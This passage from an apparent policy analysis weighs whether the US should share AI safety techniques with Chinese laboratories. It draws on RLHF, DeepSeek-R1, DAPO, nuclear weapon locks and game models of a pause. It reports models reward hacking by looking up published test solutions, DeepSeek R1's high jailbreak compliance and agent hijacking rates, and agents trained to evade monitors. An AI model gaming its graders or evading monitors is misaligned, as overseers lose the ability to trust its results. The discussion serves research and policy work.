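The opposite mistake is worse on these numbers. If the rival really needed 54 months and the sender believed it needed 8, the sender would go ahead and lose 170. The United States has made both kinds of mistake, overestimating some countries' nuclear programmes and underestimating others, according to the abstract of *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on such failures. A sender that wrongly withholds a technique loses some months of safety use but can still hand it over next year, whereas it can't take back a technique it has handed over. A government that is very unsure of the baseline therefore has some reason to wait, and to want better odds than the break-even probability before it acts.

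China's AI industry is much less secretive than Stalin's bomb project. Its laboratories publish papers and release models that anyone can test, so a sender can learn a good deal about what they had a few months ago, but far less about unreleased models or military work. The analysts' fixation on uranium is also a warning for people who judge China's progress mainly by counting its chips. A shortage of chips is a real obstacle, as poor uranium was, but when a Chinese model does something that should be impossible with the number of chips counted, the count or the theory used to interpret it is probably wrong.

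A recipient might also pretend to have a technique it wants, if it knows that the sender will share only what the recipient already has. The sender could ask for a demonstration, such as access to a model that resists the attacks in question, which would be fairly good evidence that the recipient can already use the technique for safety. Getting a rival to show that it can also use the technique to improve capabilities would be much harder, because the systems that would prove it are the ones the rival most wants to hide.

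## Existing experience in post-training

Talented researchers who have never run post-training may need many months to make a safety technique work. To teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, they need examples of such requests, a way to score the answers and a computing cluster set up for reinforcement learning. They also need to know how such training tends to go wrong. A laboratory that already trains models to write code has most of this. Its experience is part of its absorptive capacity, which helps it use shared research, but also raises the baseline for measuring counterfactual value, because the laboratory may already be using the technique.

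### How RLHF works

The developer first asks raters, who may be people or another model, to choose between answers to the same request. The answers usually come from a model already trained on examples of good answers.

The developer then fits a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and produces a score, r. Developers usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

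P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores 1 higher, and about 88% if A scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Finally, the developer optimises the main model against the reward model, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the training maximises

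r − β × D

where D measures how far the model has drifted and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what raters like. If β is too small, the main model may learn strange answers that score well but that no rater would choose, which is an example of reward hacking. If β is too large, it learns very little.

The two uses share most of this machinery:

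| Step | Shared by safety use and capability use | Needed only for safety use |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | Raters or judging models, and software to record and check their choices | Dangerous requests, and rules about what to refuse |
| Fitting the reward model | Training code and settings | Examples of safe and unsafe answers |
| Optimising | The algorithm, the cluster and checks for reward hacking | Attacks to test the refusals, and a check that the model still answers harmless requests |

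DeepSeek used much of the same process to train its reasoning model R1 for helpfulness and for safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judging models can favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It trained both reward models with the same settings and used both rewards in the same final stage of reinforcement learning. The main differences were in the data and in what the reward models read. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also read the reasoning before it.

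A laboratory that can train models for either helpfulness or safety needs little new engineering to train for the other. Giving RLHF to a capable recipient that didn't have it would therefore be risky, because the recipient could also use it to make its models more helpful.

### Christiano's argument about RLHF

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, applied a counterfactual argument to his own research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people in AI safety thought RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more useful and profitable, which sped up AI development. Christiano answered that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He said RLHF was becoming more important, but that this also made it more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He guessed, with little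 confidence, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

However, he thought that safety researchers had gained a lot by starting early. Many of the more ambitious safety methods also train a model on expensive human judgements, so researchers had to get the simple version working before they could study where it fails.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF in time. Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its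 own RLHF system.

Christiano estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. He attributed most of its success to a convenient chat interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved. He also thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good without his work.

Two OpenAI models provided some evidence of how much RLHF added. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two, including the data. Habryka's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He believed that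 Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess, and a different commenter thought that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits would have come anyway too, so Christiano's work must have been neutral. This is the problem of two uses that are sped up together. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," which is true of the harm as well as the benefits. His argument works if the work sped up the safety use more than the capability use, and he gave a reason to think it did. He and his colleagues worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he expected that companies would have developed it by the time they needed it, even without their work. Habryka's doubt about whether companies would have been ready is therefore the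 most serious objection.

The two men's estimates of ChatGPT's effect differed by at most about four months, and neither could observe what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF. A sender considering a handover to China in 2026 has an easier question to answer, because it can see what Chinese laboratories already do.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a set format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

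R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used more stages for R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, sets them out in order:

1. DeepSeek trained the base model on a small set of readable examples.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with rewards that simple rules could calculate.
3. It collected the best answers from the resulting model, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those.
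4. It applied reinforcement learning again to requests of all kinds, now with the reward models for helpfulness and safety as well.

Several of DeepSeek's training choices reflect experience with reward hacking. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. In the last stage, it used the helpfulness and safety rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

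DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, so having OpenAI's complete method from the day of the preview could have saved it at most that long. But DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It had already published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, and was building a strong base model. A laboratory with equally clever people but none of this would have needed longer, so we shouldn't treat four months as typical.

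### DAPO and the missing details

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, provides the best measurement of what a published training recipe leaves out. The researchers tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also used in one of its experiments. DeepSeek had reached 47 points on the 2024 AIME, but the team's first attempt with GRPO reached only 30. Other groups had similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details.

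The team then added five changes, one at a time, and reached 50 points in half the training steps DeepSeek had used.

| Change | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic GRPO) | 30 | – |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Let unlikely words become more likely faster | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token in a group of answers equal weight | 42 | 1 |
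| Drop questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 | 8 |

Each change fixes a specific fault. The basic setup punished any answer that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first left such answers out of the training, then added a penalty that grows with length. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and reaches its full size of −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

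The second change raised the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability from the usual 20% to 28%. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. The model therefore settled too early on phrases that were already likely, and its answers to a question became nearly identical. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the corresponding setting for R1 as 10, or 1,000%, so DeepSeek had loosened the same limit far more.

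Basic GRPO also gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. The model therefore learns too little from good reasoning in long answers and is barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. The last change, dynamic sampling, addresses questions on which all the answers earn the same reward. The model learns nothing from these, so they are replaced with questions it sometimes gets right.

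With the published recipe, a capable team got from near zero to 30 points, and it had to find the remaining 20 itself. It published its results in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's paper. If that paper prompted the work, a full explanation from DeepSeek would have saved the team two months at most. The team then released its code and 17,000 mathematics problems, so a later handover of the same fixes would have saved other experienced laboratories almost no time.

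The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller gains could be partly chance. They might also differ if the changes were made in another order, since the team reports only one sequence. We can't convert points into months of work either, because the largest gain may have been the easiest to find.

Mathematics answers are also easy to check, so the team could see at once that its score of 30 was below 47, try a fix, and see whether the score rose. A laboratory that trains a model to refuse harmful requests can measure how often known attacks succeed, but a good score doesn't show that the model will resist attacks nobody has tried yet. Details missing from a safety recipe may therefore go unnoticed for much longer, even at an experienced laboratory.

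### Chinese post-training in 2026

By 2026 several Chinese companies were describing large and elaborate post-training systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, first on examples and then with GRPO. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the relevant specialist would have given each word. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot AI's technical report, describes a similar sequence, with nine specialists that differ in subject and in how much they reason.

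DeepSeek has also stopped using conventional RLHF reward models for V4. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, the model judges answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve this judging. The company says this needs few human ratings. A better way to fit conventional reward models would therefore be of little use to DeepSeek now. Good criteria for recognising dangerous answers could be more useful, because DeepSeek already has a system that can apply them. Such criteria also wouldn't help much with programming.

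Xiaomi, best known for its phones, gives unusually full figures in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Each step of the larger run used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Over the run, that model's score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi uses dynamic sampling and credits the DAPO team for it, so at least one of the missing details is now normal practice at another laboratory.

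These sums are small for a state, but they leave out the base model, failed experiments and the work of building the tasks. Xiaomi had one agent attempt each programming task four times and another check whether the test results were correct. For cybersecurity, it drew on a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed software flaws. It also found the scoring in an existing hacking evaluation too unreliable for training and designed its own scoring. An experienced laboratory can thus repair an evaluation's faults as well as turn it into training material.

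Xiaomi's work on reward hacking is both safety and capability research. Its models sometimes passed programming tests by looking up the published solution. Xiaomi trained them on corrected examples of this behaviour, removed leaked solutions from the tasks, and gave confirmed cheating no reward. It also built a "hack agent" that searches the tasks for ways to cheat before training starts. This work makes the model safer, because a model that has learned to deceive its graders is harder to control. It also improves the model's programming, because copying answers teaches it little about fixing software.

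In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI reports new reinforcement learning algorithms for long tasks and says it has adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms. So experience in post-training is not confined to one or two Chinese companies. However, these reports come from companies that succeeded and wanted people to know it, so they don't show how many others tried and failed.

### What an inexperienced recipient lacks

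Software is no longer the main obstacle for a newcomer. *Relax* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning system and cites several others, including AReaL, slime and Nvidia's NeMo Gym. Xiaomi has also released its training framework, a set of tasks and a small model to practise on.

Data takes more work. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for English and Korean, lists 2.91 million examples for ordinary answers and 4.60 million for reasoning. The developers had to find, write or generate these in both languages. The set for ordinary answers has about 250,000 programming examples in English but only 1,000 in Korean. None of the report's categories is for safety, though some safety examples may be in the "general" one. A laboratory can gain a lot of post-training experience without learning much about refusals.

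Judgement is the hardest part of post-training experience to get from outside. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a group of six fully open models, points out that companies which release a model's weights rarely release the data, the intermediate versions or the decisions behind them. The K2-Horizon release covers the whole process, from the first stage of training to deployment. A newcomer can study this record to see what the developers did at each point, which should save it some mistakes, but it will still have to work out why its own training run is failing.

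### Four combinations

The table compares a routine technique with a new one, each given to an experienced and an inexperienced recipient. The routine technique is RLHF. The new one is a tool like Xiaomi's hack agent, assuming the sender invented it and nobody has published it yet. The months are illustrative.

| Technique | Recipient | First use without a handover | First use with a handover | Months gained |
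|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Experienced | Already in use | Already in use | 0 |
| RLHF | Inexperienced | Month 12 | Month 6 | 6 |
| Hack agent | Experienced | Month 8 | Month 1 | 7 |
| Hack agent | Inexperienced | Month 18 | Month 18 | 0 |

Giving RLHF to DeepSeek would achieve nothing, because DeepSeek has already used it for helpfulness and safety and has since replaced part of it. RAND is right that RLHF is directly dual use, but that is no longer a reason to withhold the basic method from a laboratory like DeepSeek.

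The same help would gain a national laboratory that has never trained a chatbot six months in both safety and capability use. In the earlier example, each month of safety use benefits the sender by 2 and each month of capability use harms it by 5, so the sender would lose 18 overall. But those values are for a close rival. If the recipient is so far behind that a month of capability use harms the sender by only 1, the sender gains 6.

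The hack agent is most dangerous when given to an experienced rival, which already has thousands of training tasks for it to search. The handover brings both uses forward by seven months, and at the original values the sender loses 21. The inexperienced laboratory has to build such tasks first, which takes until month 18. The method is public by then, so the handover makes no difference.

The table suggests that a routine technique usually adds little for an experienced recipient, and that such a recipient will usually exploit a new technique fastest. DAPO is an exception to the first point. GRPO was already public and the DAPO team was clearly competent, yet the team still lacked details worth 20 points. A sender should call a technique routine only if the recipient gets good results with it, and should judge any unpublished refinements separately.

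How quickly a laboratory puts a technique to use is different from how many months the handover saves it. If an experienced laboratory would have had its own hack agent working in month 2, the handover would save it one month, however quickly it used the tool. The record of o1 and DAPO suggests that a handover saves such a laboratory a few months at most if the technique's results are public and easy to check. It could save much more if the sender has kept the technique's existence secret.

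## Whether the safety benefit would have come anyway

If a Chinese laboratory was already going to train its models next month to refuse requests for help with pathogens, an American briefing on how to do it makes the world safer for a month at most. In the formula V = b × Ms − c × Mc − k, Ms, the months gained in safety use, is then at most 1. Ms is zero if the recipient learns the technique but never uses it for safety.

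A laboratory can know how to make its models safer and still not do it. The work takes engineers' time and computing power, and a model clumsily trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse harmless ones, which annoys customers. The developer may also have little incentive, since most of the harm from a leaked nerve gas recipe falls on other people. It may lack the practical skill, or suspect that a rival's safety tool contains a hidden flaw.

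Sharing safety research gives a rival state know-how and sometimes lowers the cost of making its AI safe. It doesn't change the rival's incentives, and if the rival distrusts the sender, receiving more research won't change that.

Suppose the recipient would start the safety use twelve months sooner if it acted on what it received, and let q be the probability that it does. With b at 2, the expected benefit is 24q. The harm is not multiplied by q, because a company needs no persuading to improve its product. If the handover also brings capability use forward by two months, with c at 5 and k at 2, the harm is 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. The handover is then worthwhile only if q is above one half.

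China's record in other dangerous industries is a reason not to set q too low. In a profile by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that China has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. This is good evidence that Chinese institutions can take safety seriously, at least where an accident would ruin the operator. But China bought many of its aircraft and early reactors abroad and worked for years with foreign manufacturers and regulators, so the record is poor evidence that Chinese institutions would have achieved it without foreign help.

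### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-studied handovers of safety technology to rivals concern nuclear weapons. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. American laboratories developed it around 1960, when the United States kept many of its weapons at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress who toured those bases in late 1960 found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe.

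The early locks were simple switches that blocked the weapon's arming circuit until someone entered a short code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, publicly described the idea at a conference in Michigan. A country that could build a hydrogen bomb needed little more than that description to design its own lock. Bucknall and colleagues give this simplicity as one reason the United States could share the basic designs with the Soviet Union, since Americans could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons.

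Later locks were much harder to share. A thief with tools and enough time could cut a simple switch out of a stolen bomb, so designers put the lock deep inside the warhead, lengthened the code and made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong attempts. Explaining why such a lock resists tampering also reveals a good deal about the warhead around it. To fit one to a foreign warhead, engineers would need tacit knowledge from the people who built the original, and those people would need to see the foreign design.

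In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding compares four cases of American nuclear safety assistance: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. He argues that a government can share a simple safety technology whenever it sees a benefit, but that sharing a complex one requires close technical cooperation and therefore trust. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, Hatz notes that both sides need this trust because each risks exposing sensitive information.

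By the 1990s the locks were complex, and the United States did not share them with China. American officials feared that teaching China how the locks worked would also teach it how to bypass American ones. China was interested in American expertise. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and security that was "eager to learn". Weapons scientists from the two countries began an exchange in 1994 that covered the storage and monitoring of nuclear material. The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

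Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might steal one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had given Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, but not the locks that prevent unauthorized use of American weapons. American lawyers saw legal obstacles, and some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis feared that an American lock might hide a switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. Even if the United States had offered the locks, Pakistan might therefore not have used them.

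Russia received the most help. American and Soviet scientists had already measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. In 1994 the American and Russian governments agreed on an exchange about warhead safety and security, and their weapons scientists then worked together for about a decade. To reduce the risk of disclosure, they agreed beforehand on what each side could reveal, and shared procedures and general techniques instead of particular designs.

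A handover of AI safety research could resemble either the speech in Michigan or the exchange with Russia. An American official could explain in an afternoon that a developer should check a model's answers with a separate filter. Showing a Chinese laboratory how to make that filter withstand determined attackers might take months of work alongside its engineers. The two countries have few contacts to build on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement between them on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries met in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

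### What the Soviet case proves

The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, but it might have done so without the American disclosure. Communist Party leaders were anxious to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of disobedient officers, and in the early years they kept many warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. They had a strong motive to find a better safeguard, and a coded switch is a simple idea. To show that the disclosure mattered, a historian would need Soviet records of when and why engineers began work on the locks.

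The early lock was simple enough to share easily, so the Soviets would probably have thought of it themselves. This makes the case harder to use as a model. If a rival can adopt a technique after hearing one speech, it could often have devised that technique soon anyway. Passing on something the rival could not have devised usually takes much more than a speech. There are exceptions, including good ideas that are obvious only after somebody has had them.

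A disclosure with almost no downside can be worthwhile even if its effect is small, though. Suppose that the Soviet arsenal carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of an unauthorised launch each year, that locks halved this risk, and that the American disclosure brought them forward by two years. The disclosure would then have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a launch. This effect is tiny by the standards of most policies, but large for a speech. With k and Mc near zero, even a modest chance of bringing the locks forward was enough to justify the disclosure.

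Pakistan is a rough comparison, since it did not get the American locks. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks that Pakistan designed itself. If so, the American refusal delayed the locks by some years at most. But outsiders can't inspect these locks, and a poor lock might be easy to bypass.

Ding's cases help explain when the United States shares safety technology, but a sender needs to know how much safer the recipient becomes. The cases also differed in more than complexity and trust. The Soviet Union had far more weapons aimed at the United States than Pakistan could ever have, so Washington had more to gain from helping the Soviets.

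### Safer systems and bolder use

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. For example, RAND worries that American "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations drive faster.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons show how this could happen. A government that stores its weapons in pieces, away from the missiles, has little reason to worry about a rogue officer launching one, but it also can't launch one quickly in a war. A reliable lock also protects against the rogue officer, so the government can take the risk of assembling the weapons and moving them closer to the front. American officials feared this outcome, which was a reason not to share the locks. Soviet leaders who trusted their locks could likewise have kept more warheads mounted on missiles or stationed more in allied countries.

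The United States itself may have behaved this way. Locks helped address Congress's objections to keeping nuclear weapons at allied bases, and by the end of the 1960s there were about 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks were not the only reason for the build-up, but it would have been harder to justify without them.

Hatz describes a formal version of the argument, a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of an arms race and a patent race. In that model, investing in safety can raise total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, which is discouraging for the United States and China.

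Whether risk compensation cancels the benefit depends on its size. Expected damage is roughly the number of uses times the probability of failure in each use times the damage a failure does. If a technique cuts the probability of failure by a share s, the recipient has to multiply its exposure (uses times damage) by more than

1 / (1 − s)

for total risk to rise. If failures become half as likely, exposure has to more than double. If they become only a tenth less likely, an increase of about 11% is enough. RAND's concern about "marginally safer but still unreliable" systems in military use is therefore the strongest version of the argument, because a small improvement leaves little room for bolder behaviour. Moving a model from an office into a missile warning system could also raise the damage from a failure by far more than any of these factors.

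The evidence from seat belts is mostly reassuring. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefits of compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws across American states had reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. This evidence may not apply to armies, because an army adopts a weapon partly to use it near the limits of what is safe.

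A better reply is that the recipient may deploy the systems whether or not they are safe. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target for AI agents and intelligent devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, without making it conditional on American help with safety. Where deployment is going ahead anyway, a safer model reduces risk. The objection is more serious for uses that the recipient is holding back because it doesn't trust the technology. A sender that knew of such a use would have good reason to withhold research that would make it work.

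### Safety practice at Chinese developers

Chinese developers already have a lot of practice in making models refuse. A February 2024 technical standard, which China's regulators use for public chatbots, requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Most of the risks the standard lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights.

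Chinese companies learned to train models to refuse political questions because, under these rules, they could not offer a public chatbot otherwise. An American briefing on the general method would tell them very little. They could use the same method to teach a model to refuse questions about pathogens if they wanted to or the government made them.

Results on other kinds of danger have been much worse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals). The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. Software agents based on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

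CAISI is an agency of the rival government, and its test is more than a year old. DeepSeek's own paper on R1 rates the model more favorably, calling its safety moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It also reports that safety improves greatly with an external system that screens requests and answers. But DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the screening. Giving DeepSeek a better filter would therefore protect only the users of its own service.

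We can't tell from the 94% figure why the refusals failed. DeepSeek had already trained a reward model for safety, so it knew the basic method. It may have lacked examples of clever attacks, in which case a handover could have helped a great deal, or it may have thought the problem was not worth much effort. A sender could try to distinguish these explanations by watching whether a laboratory defends against attacks that are already public. If its next two models still fall for a well-known trick, the laboratory probably doesn't lack information.

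China also has some of the relevant knowledge. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including biological attacks and loss of control. Most companies that train the largest models had published nothing comparable. That month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades in its safety index. The index partly measures what companies disclose, which disadvantages those that answer to a regulator in private.

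Bucknall and colleagues record a set of voluntary safety commitments from a think tank under China's industry ministry, which 17 companies were the first to sign. Zhipu AI also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signing is very weak evidence of what a company does, but it gives a sender something to offer help with. A company that has promised to test for dangerous capabilities but doesn't know how is a much better recipient than one that has made no such promise.

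RAND wrote in January 2025 that the United States "quite clearly leads" China in technical safety. The test results are consistent with this, but the lead partly reflects what companies choose to do, as well as what they know how to do. The gap looks most like missing know-how in resisting new attacks and protecting agents from planted instructions. A developer has a commercial reason to protect its agents, since customers don't want an agent that follows strangers' instructions. That makes the developer more likely to use American help, but it also means it would probably have worked on the problem soon anyway.

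### Matched safety research during a pause

An agreement could give the recipient a reason to use safety research. Gan models a joint pause in which the leader and the follower also commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it. In his main example, this term lets both countries keep the agreement until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

Without the term, each country in the model values cooperation at 2.5, an undetected breakout (a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer) at 3.2, and an open race at 1. A country caught breaking out falls back to the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Monitoring has to achieve this within the time that a cheating follower needs to catch up. That time shrinks during the pause as computing power grows, so monitoring has to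 become more intensive and more expensive. If C, T and R are the values of cooperation, breakout and race, and η is the cost of monitoring, the shortest catch-up time at which both countries will still pay is

η × ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / (C − R)

With η at 27 this is 6.89 months, which the follower's catch-up time reaches at month 18.9.

The follower in the model normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Matching the leader's safety research lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of 32% before rounding. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk he had assumed for the game's cooperative outcome, which raises the value of cooperation to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement now holds until the catch-up time falls to 5.44 months, which happens at month 25.5.

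The result depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, safety research has no effect on capability, so Mc is zero by construction, but a real sender would worry about capability spillover. Matching cuts 1.45 months from the catch-up time the agreement needs, so the whole extension would disappear if the shared research also shortened the follower's catch-up time by the same amount.

Gan also assumes that a country that breaks the agreement goes back to its own safety programme, so that only cooperation becomes safer. But a recipient can't forget research it has already received. If it kept the benefit, cheating and racing would become safer too, and the agreement would gain less. Gan chose the 10% risk for the example, so he presents the extension as an illustration of the size of the effect, not an estimate.

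The scenario behind the model has much higher risks, with a race ending in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research during the pause has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. This is risk compensation again, but here the leader's greater willingness to take a risk helps to sustain the agreement.

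Another of Gan's calculations more closely resembles a handover. It assumes that both countries eventually reach the end of the capability scale, and it compares a follower whose own safety research is as productive as the leader's with one that learns at half the leader's rate but also adopts half of the leader's progress. The figures are probabilities of a global catastrophe.

| Leader's policy | Follower learns at half the leader's rate | Follower learns as fast as the leader by itself | Follower learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's progress |
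|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |

If the leader pauses, the follower can cut the risk by 47 percentage points by adopting the leader's safety research. But a follower with an equally good programme of its own would get 32 of those points without help, so the value of sharing depends heavily on how good the follower's own research would have been. If the leader races, sharing achieves little, because the leader has less time to produce useful safety research before both countries have very dangerous systems.

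### Help that favours safety use

A sender wants to give help that the recipient will use, that it would not soon have had anyway, and that does little for capability. The table applies the formula to six kinds of help for a close rival, again with b at 2 and c at 5. The months and the values of k are illustrative guesses.

| Help | Ms | Mc | k | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that have defeated refusals, with advice on training against them | 6 | 0 | 4 | +8 |
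| Tests of systems that monitor models | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | +4.5 |
| A shared standard for reporting incidents | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Ways of checking how much computing power a developer used | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Engineers who visit for several months | 8 | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| Methods for drawing out a model's best performance | 3 | 3 | 1 | −10 |

Prompts that have got past a model's refusals do well because they are of little use for programming, but they are also sensitive, since some attacks that work on Chinese models may also work on American ones. The sender could reduce k by leaving out attacks that it has not yet fixed in its own systems, though this would also reduce Ms. The risk of exposing American models is the nearest equivalent in AI to the fear about picking locks, but a software company can fix a weakness faster than an army can change its locks.

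Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating monitoring and control systems avoids some of the dangers of evaluating models directly. A test of whether a monitor notices an AI agent doing something forbidden reveals little about how to make the agent more capable. A developer could still train an agent to evade it, but the test helps a rival far less than a set of scored hacking tasks would.

Bucknall and colleagues favour protocols and verification. Neither side learns any safety technique from protocols that record only what both already know, so the value of such protocols has to come from changing what companies do. For example, a common definition of an AI incident could let each government compare its records with the other's, and regulators and customers can hold a company to a published safety framework. Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing protocols in terms of outcomes instead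 of actions, which makes them less technical. They also warn that governments and companies use standards to promote their own interests, though they regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

They also propose standards for protecting model weights from theft. These standards would be less useful in China, because several leading laboratories there let anyone download the weights of their best models. They could still help protect models that a laboratory decides not to release, which may be the most dangerous ones.

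Verification scores badly in the table because checking how much computing power a developer used doesn't make any model safer. The formula leaves out its main benefit, which is making an agreement possible. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause supportable until month 31.8, longer than matched safety research does. A sender that wanted a pause could sensibly accept a k of 3 for that benefit, but one with no prospect of an agreement would gain nothing from letting inspectors see its data centres.

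Some kinds of verification carry more risk than others. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for proving how much computing power a training run used would contribute little to capability. They think formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about. A partner could also hide a backdoor in a jointly designed verification tool and use it to fake compliance, so they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Countries could also limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and AI inspectors could similarly use instruments that measure computing power and record nothing about the building's security.
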